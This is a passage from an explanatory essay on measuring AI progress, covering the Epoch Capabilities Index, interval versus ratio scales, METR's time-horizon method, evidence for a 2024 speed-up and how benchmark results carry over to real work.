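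In practice nobody knows the slopes beforehand, and real scores never line up this neatly. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all 1,324 scores together, with a small penalty for extreme values. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because so few results would connect a model only weakly to the rest.

A test influences a model's estimate mainly when the model is on the steep part of the curve. A score of 99% is compatible with a wide range of capabilities, so it shows little except that the test was easy. Most models do badly on new benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

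### Anchors and error bars

The scores determine only relative positions. If we add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, all the gaps stay the same and so do all the predicted scores. Doubling the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes changes nothing either. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now stretches the scale so that these two models sit at 130 and 150. GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in any meaningful sense, because the zero is arbitrary. (Whether a 10-point step means the same everywhere on the scale is a harder question.)

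The current version of the ECI is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of one best fit. It estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark and assumes less noise when the predicted score is near 0% or 100%. If scores on a benchmark typically miss the prediction by 10 points when the prediction is 50%, the typical miss is assumed to be 6 points when it is 90%. Epoch AI publishes the average of each model's plausible values with a 90% credible interval. If the assumptions hold, the true value has a 90% chance of lying inside that interval. The two anchor models have no interval because the scale fixes their values.

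In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with a score of 162.5 and an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within 1.5 points of it. The intervals in that data came from an earlier resampling method. Gaps this small are weak grounds for calling one of the four the most capable, though overlapping intervals don't prove a tie, because the models share some of the uncertainty, such as how far the scale stretches beyond GPT-5. The uncertainty can be far larger for older models, and one small model from 2023 had an interval from 33 to 72.

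A model's ECI can also change after its release, even if nobody tests it again. Each new result can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, which changes the estimated capability of every model tested on it.

Anthropic has adapted Epoch's code to make its own capability index, the AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of outside notes, the AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. The company can use it to score a model before release, on tests that are less likely to have leaked. However, few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Outsiders also can't recalculate AECI scores, because they depend on unpublished tests.

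### The case for one number

The formula gives each model a single capability, C, so it treats skill at coding and skill at geography as the same thing. The main argument for doing so is that scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Psychologists similarly found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and IQ scores summarise this general factor. Because benchmark scores are correlated, Ren and colleagues' single capability score captured most of the variation between their models. Ho and colleagues also describe Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data as theirs, which found that two combinations of benchmark scores explained most of the variation. The combination that explained more of it roughly matched Ho and colleagues' capability score.

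The formula also predicts scores fairly well with one number per model, accounting for about 86% of the variation in the scores that Ho and colleagues collected. The exact shape of the curve hardly matters for this, since a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% did just as well. When they refitted the formula 100 times on random selections of benchmarks, the best models' estimated rate of improvement mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 using all the benchmarks. The finding that models improved steadily is therefore fairly secure, but the estimate of how fast they improved is less certain.

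A stricter test is whether the index predicts results that were not used to build it. Ho and colleagues compared it with each model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. They fitted a line relating index scores to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data for the same test. However, newer models tend to do better on almost any test, so some of this agreement would appear even if the index and the time horizon measured rather different abilities.

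Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to well-known tests. They estimated capabilities twice, once using benchmarks on which a leading developer had published a score and once using benchmarks on which none had. The first estimates were 0.12 units higher, about a fifth of a year's progress at the usual rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, so the difference may be due to chance. But each group had only nine or ten benchmarks, so the comparison could easily have missed moderate tuning.

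### What the choice of benchmarks does

"General" capability here means capability across the chosen benchmarks. Ho and colleagues say their set probably leans towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. The index also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles the weight of its questions, even though the questions and answers stay the same.

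The choice of tests can also change the apparent trend. If researchers add several hard coding benchmarks to an index, a new model that is especially good at coding will seem like a bigger advance, partly because the index now gives coding more weight. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that this effect helps explain an apparent speed-up in 2024, when many new tests of coding, mathematics and multi-step reasoning appeared.

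Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how much a given model's score depends on the choice of benchmarks. It keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from the tests in one field. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a maths ECI of 160 does as well on maths tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The results can't show whether models are improving faster at maths than at software engineering over the long run, because the method scales every field to the general index's pace.

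The general index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and almost none of them are about cybersecurity. Epoch AI therefore added 34 cyber benchmarks to produce a separate Cyber ECI. A model could become much better at breaking into computer networks with little effect on its general score, which is a serious limitation when using the general index to judge catastrophic risk.

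A single number can hide uneven abilities, even when the tests are well chosen. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a geography test that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Burnham called the second pattern in the data "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

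Fixed-weight averages have the same problem. Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 overall on the Artificial Analysis index, but 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning. A model with 26 in every category would have the same total but suit different users. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. In the five-step attack described earlier, nearly all the extra danger came from improvement at a single step, which a broad index could easily miss.

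Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt found that including a wider variety of tests, an obvious remedy, makes the combined ranking less stable. Their paper, *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), treats tasks as voters and models as candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant candidates and avoid letting one voter decide everything. In the win-rate example above, irrelevant candidates affected the result when two weak models changed the winner.

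Zhang and Hardt measured diversity by how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models, and stability by how far the overall ranking can move after a change that shouldn't matter. One such change, for collections that combine rankings, is adding weak models. Another, for collections that average scores, is moving the scores on one task closer together without changing their order. Across seven collections that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more diverse ones were less stable.

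If every task puts the models in the same order, almost any way of combining the tasks gives that order, so a stable ranking may just mean that the tests are all alike. But if one model does better on the coding tests and another on the science tests, which one ranks higher depends on small details of the method. The ECI's slopes can correct for some of the squeezing, but they can't determine how much coding should count against science.

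### Rating what each task demands

Another approach describes a model by a profile of abilities. Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences, on a scale from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. An AI model then applied the rubrics to thousands of questions from 63 tasks. A question about an obscure chemical reaction might get a 4 for scientific knowledge and a 1 for reasoning.

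They then used the results of 15 language models to estimate, for each scale, the level at which each model succeeds about half the time. The curve is much like the ECI's, but a question's difficulty is rated from its content rather than from how other models did on it, so the rating doesn't change when stronger models arrive. The ratings can also help check a benchmark's construct validity, for instance by showing that a "reasoning" test mostly demands specialist knowledge.

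Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. These predictions were better than those of systems that worked directly from the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks new to the predictor. An overall index can't make such predictions for a new test until some models have taken it, because it has no other way to estimate the test's difficulty.

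The ratings still depend on how well people wrote the rubrics and how accurately the AI model applied them. If one model is ahead on ten scales and behind on eight, someone would again have to choose weights to decide which is more capable overall.

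## Whether equal steps on a scale are equal progress

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in September 2026 Claude Fable 5 was 12.5 points above GPT-5. We can conclude that the step up to Fable 5 was a little over 60% as big as the step up to GPT-5 only if a point near 160 represents as much progress as a point near 140. The ECI's formula fits benchmark scores well, but a good fit doesn't guarantee that equal steps on the scale are equal progress.

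### What each claim needs from a scale

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They show who beat whom, but the gap between first and second place could be a hundredth of a second or ten minutes.

Celsius is an interval scale, which means equal differences in the number are equal differences in temperature. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees is half as big as a rise from 20 to 40. That stays true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 36 degrees. But 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero on the scale is only the freezing point of water.

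Length is a ratio scale. Zero length means no length at all, so one plank really can be twice as long as another.

| Claim about AI models | What the scale must have | Kind of scale |
|---|---|---|
| B is better than A | The right order | Ordinal |
| The step from B to C was bigger than the step from A to B | Equal steps | Interval |
| Progress is twice as fast as it was two years ago | Equal steps | Interval |
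| C is twice as capable as A | Equal steps and a true zero | Ratio |
| Capability grows by 50% a year | Equal steps and a true zero | Ratio |

A claim that progress was "twice as fast" doesn't require a scale with a true zero, because the speed of progress is the difference between two scores divided by the time between them, and moving the zero doesn't change that difference.

Suppose the best models of four successive years score 1, 2, 4 and 8. Progress seems to be accelerating. But if we take the base-2 logarithm of each score, we get 0, 1, 2 and 3, and progress seems steady. The order of the models is the same either way. If we can trust only the order, we can't tell from the scores whether progress sped up.

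METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). That figure holds for capability itself only if equal steps on the index are equal gains in capability.

### How the time horizon works

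METR's best-known measure avoids arbitrary points altogether. A model's time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The formula is

P(success) = σ( α(log h − log t) )

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon and α is a slope. This is the ECI's formula with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. But METR doesn't have to infer difficulty from the models' results, because it can time people doing the tasks. Take a model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1 (using natural logarithms). It has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, about 67% on a one-hour task and about 33% on a four-hour task.

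METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions as the AI. METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so one success in an hour and another in four hours make a two-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that a task typically gets about four attempts. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

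These times are noisy. METR (2026) checked its own statistics and estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates fall within a factor of four. The times also depend on who does the work. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as hired contractors on tasks that came from maintaining METR's code.

A time horizon of eight hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do a day's work in any job, because the tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, unlike the work in most jobs.

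The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, because a model is more reliable on shorter tasks. How much shorter depends on the slope. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, and with a slope of 0.6 it is about a tenth as long. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

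### Why the estimates widen at the top

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. None of METR's tasks takes a person more than about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The confidence interval for that model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

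Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can spare a month. METR made its task set 34% larger in January 2026 but reported that the larger set was nearly saturated by February (METR, 2026).

Near the top of the scale, a model's measured horizon can also fall when the model makes fewer mistakes, which shouldn't happen with a measure of capability. When METR edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, including some it had failed, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, so it reached 50% only at long task lengths. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter length.

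The horizon's growth rate is more certain than its exact length. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR happened to use stronger people on the harder tasks, which remains untested.

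Even a reliable doubling time doesn't make every doubling an equal step. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian allowed a curve instead, and their version better predicted results that weren't used to fit it. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

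### The argument that no scale has equal steps

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues more generally that no current measure is an interval scale of AI capability. He borrows Lizka Vaintrob's comparison of a benchmark to a funhouse mirror, which keeps your head above your feet but stretches some parts of you and squashes others.

He starts from two links between a score and capability. The score has to reflect what the test measures, and what the test measures has to reflect what we care about. Loose links are enough to rank people or models. If you get 6 out of 10 on a maths test and I get 4, you are probably better at maths, but nobody would say you are 50% better. Both links would have to be almost exact to justify that claim.

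Equal steps on a scale are sometimes equal progress. A person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. But a footballer who runs 10% faster isn't a 10% better footballer, even though we can measure running speed on a ratio scale.

Benchmark designers set the size of each step when they choose the tasks, usually without meaning to. If a benchmark has 300 maths problems and 60 of them can be solved with the same technique, a model that learns the technique gains 20 percentage points. Another model might make a deeper advance and gain only five, because only 15 of the problems need it.

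Lewis argues that combining many benchmarks doesn't remove the problem, because the size of each step then depends on the curve that the index assumes. On the ECI's logistic curve, for a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% takes about one unit of capability, and so does going from 88% to 95%. On a straight line, the first gain would be more than three times as large as the second. The two shapes fit Ho and colleagues' data equally well, so we can't tell from the data which sizes are right. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

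But Lewis says the choice of curve mostly affects fine details, such as the gap between two neighbouring models, and leaves the broad trend much the same.

He puts more weight on the fact that designers write benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If real gains were shrinking but each new benchmark spread its scores over a narrower range of ability than the last, scores could still climb as fast as before. The ECI estimates each benchmark's slope to correct for this, but the estimate depends on assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. The index also has little data. It covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, whereas a test for people may have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers.

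Time horizons escape some of these criticisms because hours are a real unit with a real zero. Lewis objects that hours measure task length, not ability. Research on how long people take to answer test questions suggests that time grows exponentially with difficulty, and that a less able person takes some multiple of a more able person's time. If equal steps in difficulty multiply human time by a constant factor, the time horizon of a model that improves by equal steps will grow exponentially. METR's data fit this pattern, with a model's horizon roughly doubling for each additional 6% of the tasks it solves.

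Lewis then asks what would follow if capability were proportional to the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, an increase of 426 minutes. Since 426 is more than 293, this single version update would be a greater advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to and including Opus 4.5.

The objection holds even though the estimate for Opus 4.6 is uncertain. The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than all earlier gains combined, and the estimates for those models are better. Any quantity that doubles every six months gains more in its latest seven months than in all the time before.

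On a logarithmic scale, the paradox disappears. Opus 4.6 was about 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5, which was about 13 doublings above GPT-2. On this scale, the update was about a tenth as large as the advance from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, which sounds more reasonable. But if we prefer the logarithm for that reason, we are relying on our intuition about the size of the advance, which the scale was meant to measure.

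### What we can still say

One response is to treat hours as an amount of labour rather than a measure of intelligence. Employers buy labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth roughly twice as much. The paradox is then less troubling, since a model update could well add more useful work than all earlier models provided. Lewis finds this reasonable but thinks horizons are only loosely linked to usefulness. While horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's estimates of AI's effect on software developers' productivity went from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats.

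Lewis prefers to measure progress in money. What customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much it is worth to them, though not how much more capable it is. Money is a flawed measure too, because revenue also depends on competition and subsidies, and it arrives late. One reader of the essay pointed out that on current trends Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

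We can also compare an advance with the usual pace. Epoch AI roughly holds that a change in its index's trend indicates a real change in the rate of progress, and that equal steps on the index are about equally impressive. The evidence that equal steps are equally impressive is mixed. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 may be double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, although the later step impressed many people less. They suggested that the many models released in between had made the change feel gradual, or that the estimates for the older models were unreliable. Lewis attributes the sizes of the steps to the modelling assumptions.

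Some comparisons with the past need only the order of the scores. In Epoch AI's data from late 2025, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, scored 145.1. The first model to pass that score was OpenAI's o3, released in April. Kimi was therefore nearly seven months behind, though error in either score could change that figure. Stretching or squeezing the scale wouldn't change it. But we can't use such a lag to judge whether the whole field is speeding up.

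Even the ranking of two models can depend on the subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

Lewis accepts that we can often rank the gaps between models, as well as the models themselves, when the gaps differ greatly in size. We don't need a unit of democracy to know that the United States is closer to Iceland in how democratic it is than to North Korea. Likewise, the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-5 is surely greater than the distance from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5. His standard for an interval scale is very demanding, and many useful claims don't have to meet it. If progress seems to speed up on several scales whose steps come from different assumptions, the speed-up is harder to dismiss as a quirk of one scale,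 though it could still come from a distortion they share.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI first looked for a speed-up in the ECI using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only the 17 that had set a new record, then fitted two straight lines that met at the date that fitted the data best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date, 8 April 2024, and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

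The 90% confidence interval was 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one. The speed-up could have been anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and its date anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. By one standard calculation, the scores were 5.7 times as probable if the trend had a bend as if it was a single straight line, which is moderate evidence for a bend. Epoch AI didn't test whether progress had been accelerating smoothly all along.

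Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published that April, was more thorough. It used four measures:

- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index that combines several maths benchmarks;
- an index made from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

Epoch AI tried eight curves for each measure. The simplest was one straight line. Another had a separate straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A third allowed a single bend. The other five curved upwards by varying amounts, and the most extreme would reach infinity on a specific date.

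A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict poorly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data they hadn't been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early models and measured its prediction error on models from the next six months. Then it added one more model to the early group and repeated the test, continuing until the data ran out. This method is called expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, because releasing models more often can make a developer seem to be progressing faster. The main results held in all four.

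Three of the measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and WeirdML showed none. On those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Some of the upward curves predicted nearly as well on particular measures, so the study supports an acceleration but doesn't settle its exact form.

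On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. But there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real bend in the trend.

Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have sped up as much outside maths and programming. The three measures on which it did speed up mostly cover these subjects. A computer can easily check the answers in both, so they are well suited to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success.

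### A rival explanation

Lewis suspects that the many new maths, coding and reasoning benchmarks tilted the index towards what reasoning models do best. In the ECI's estimates, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. WeirdML is one benchmark with a fairly shallow slope, so under his explanation too it would show no bend.

He sees a similar shift in METR's tasks, where the easiest quarter or so are mostly single actions and most of the rest take several steps. On tasks with many steps, small differences in reliability produce large differences in success. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of getting ten in a row rises from about 35% to 60%. Models' scores began to climb faster at about the time they mastered the single actions. The ECI and the time horizon may therefore both show faster progress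 in 2024 because both began to rely on multi-step tests around then.

Lewis rightly calls this evidence "far from conclusive". The ECI estimates a slope for every benchmark, so it may have corrected for the steeper ones. Very easy and very hard benchmarks may also have shallow slopes only because most of the models in the data score near the top or bottom.

His explanation is more worrying for the time horizon, because METR's formula gives each model its own slope but doesn't account for some tasks separating strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do. Yet when METR dropped the single-action tasks, the horizons changed by less than 10%. This is some evidence against a large distortion, but it is a poor check on the years before 2024, because weak models can do little except the short tasks.

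The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where longer tasks are hardly any harder, could also have made progress in 2024 seem fast. In Epoch AI's data, the longest horizon was about 9 minutes in November 2023 and 39 minutes in December 2024, so the leading models spent most of that year in this range. But the flat stretch doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because growth didn't slow once the models were past it. The longest horizon rose to 137 minutes by August 2025, a 3.5-fold increase in eight months.

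On this evidence, progress on maths and programming tests probably sped up, but it is much less certain that AI capability in general began to improve almost twice as fast.

More data could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could calculate the ECI once from benchmarks published before 2024 and once from later ones. A real speed-up should appear in both, at least until the older tests saturate. Lewis didn't try this because each set would have so few scores that failing to find a bend would mean little. Researchers would first have to run more of the old models on the new tests and more of the new models on the old ones, and they would have to do it soon, because some of the old models are no longer publicly available.

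METR's existing results may allow an easier test. If the bend comes from joining easy and hard tasks, each developer's progress should appear to speed up when its models master the single actions, whatever the date. If reasoning models cause the bend, the speed-up should come when that developer starts releasing them. Developers that reached these two points in a different order would be especially informative.

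A speed-up on tests in other subjects, such as legal drafting or historical research, would count against Lewis's explanation, because the new reasoning benchmarks could hardly have produced it. But the absence of a speed-up would fit both explanations, since Epoch AI also expects less acceleration where answers are hard to check.

Researchers could also avoid the problem of scale by timing similar groups of people as they do the same kind of work with each new generation of models. Hours saved are on a ratio scale and are closer to what most people want to know.

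## Whether test results carry over to real work

METR timed people in this way for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model some extra training. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

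Measuring in hours solves the problem of scale, but this pilot had only one task, which could be scored by timing it. Someone preparing a court case, or even the same programmer on a different project, might gain much more or much less. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. The fourth premise in the chain from a score to a catastrophe, that the capability shows in real work, depends on it.

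### Why tests mislead in both directions

METR's time-horizon tasks come with clear instructions and require no prior knowledge of the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Most jobs also involve colleagues, earlier conversations and goals that no program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

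According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), software maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. A contributor can often fix a rejected change, but someone has to review it first, and the benchmark score doesn't include the reviewer's time.

The value of a 50% success rate depends on whether users can predict the failures. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks GPT-5 always completes can give it those tasks with little checking.

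Tests can also understate how useful a model is. METR's tests limit the time and tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) that an agent can use. Real users may use far more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use AI, found that one in ten used more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day.

Real users can also step in when an agent gets stuck. In over half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone intervened at least once. Many of these tasks might have failed if the model had been tested on its own, even though a short correction may have been enough to save a researcher most of a day's work.

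Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a huge game to a new platform. These projects would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested. But the projects were all very well specified, so they are stronger evidence that the tests underrated agents on clean tasks than on messy ones.

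### The developer trials

In METR's best-known experiment, run in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Without random assignment, developers could have used AI only on the tasks where they expected it to help most.

The developers thought that AI had made them about 20% faster, but METR found that it had made them about 20% slower. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, attributes the misjudgement partly to their inexperience with AI. The models were from the era of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown finding is out of date. The misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

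METR then ran a follow-up with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these models do speed developers up materially, but that the experiment can no longer measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to do it without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so its raw data probably understate the speedup.

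Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If someone works on three tasks in parallel and finishes them all in an hour, each task took an hour by the clock, although the total time was also only an hour.

### Week-long tasks and judgement

In November 2026, METR published results on a new set of tasks, some much longer than the old ones and some more open-ended. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models and the skills needed for AI research. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

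Models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One likely reason is how developers train them. Reinforcement learning depends on quick checks of success, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

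Models are improving at these tasks too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But two grades a year apart are too few to calculate a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

OpenAI found similarly uneven results in its own work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Programmers can usually test inference code, so the lack of a checkable answer probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

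### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the same OpenAI data, and similar data from Google, to argue that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He estimated models' horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data for matching models, and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

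Naam also compared the internal data with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer, because the larger ones compare one company's everyday results with another company's stronger model.

Even so, the two kinds of horizon measure different things. METR mostly times people who are new to a project. OpenAI's September report sorted tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, the gap could be as large as the tenfold difference between METR's engineers and its contractors. A task that METR would list as five hours might then count as half an hour at OpenAI, so the same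 work would give the model a horizon a tenth as long.

Ordinary error in METR's timings could change its horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is too little to explain the gap. ErnestScribbler also found that allowing for people's failed attempts would make METR's horizons 28–47% longer, which would widen the gap.

Some real requests also fail for reasons that have little to do with their length, an objection that Naam discusses. For example, the instructions may be hopelessly vague or the task impossible. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 1, so its 80% horizon is 2 hours. Now suppose that 15% of requests fail whatever their length. To succeed at 80% overall, the model must succeed at about 94% of the rest, which it can do only on tasks of up to 30 minutes. Its 80% horizon therefore falls from 2 hours to 30 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only from 8 hours to 5.6.

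A tenfold difference from familiarity with the code and a fourfold difference from doomed requests would together produce a 40-fold gap, even if the model were equally skilled in both settings. I chose the 15% for illustration, and nobody has shown that the tenfold difference applies at OpenAI. But the example shows how sensitive the 80% horizon is to the choice of tasks.

The gap seems smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks, which suggests a 50% horizon of two to three hours. METR's work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is roughly 13 to 20 times as long, if it is also for 50% success. This comparison doesn't require extrapolating from an index, but OpenAI's researchers may have been using weaker models as well as Astra.

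Naam is right that a time horizon is a poor guide to the length of task people can safely delegate at work, because real work includes vague requests and someone has to deal with the failures. But this doesn't mean the models are 33 times less capable than METR's tests suggest.

Naam's evidence about growth is harder to answer. If the internal horizon were always too short by the same factor, it would still double as fast as METR's. Yet Naam, using figures from OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), finds that the company's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. The mix of tasks may explain some of this. OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents higher-level work as the agents improve, so a two-hour task in October may have been harder than a two-hour task in June. OpenAI could test this explanation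 by running each new model on a saved set of old requests.

### Tests made from paid work

Some benchmarks test models on work that people have been or could be paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

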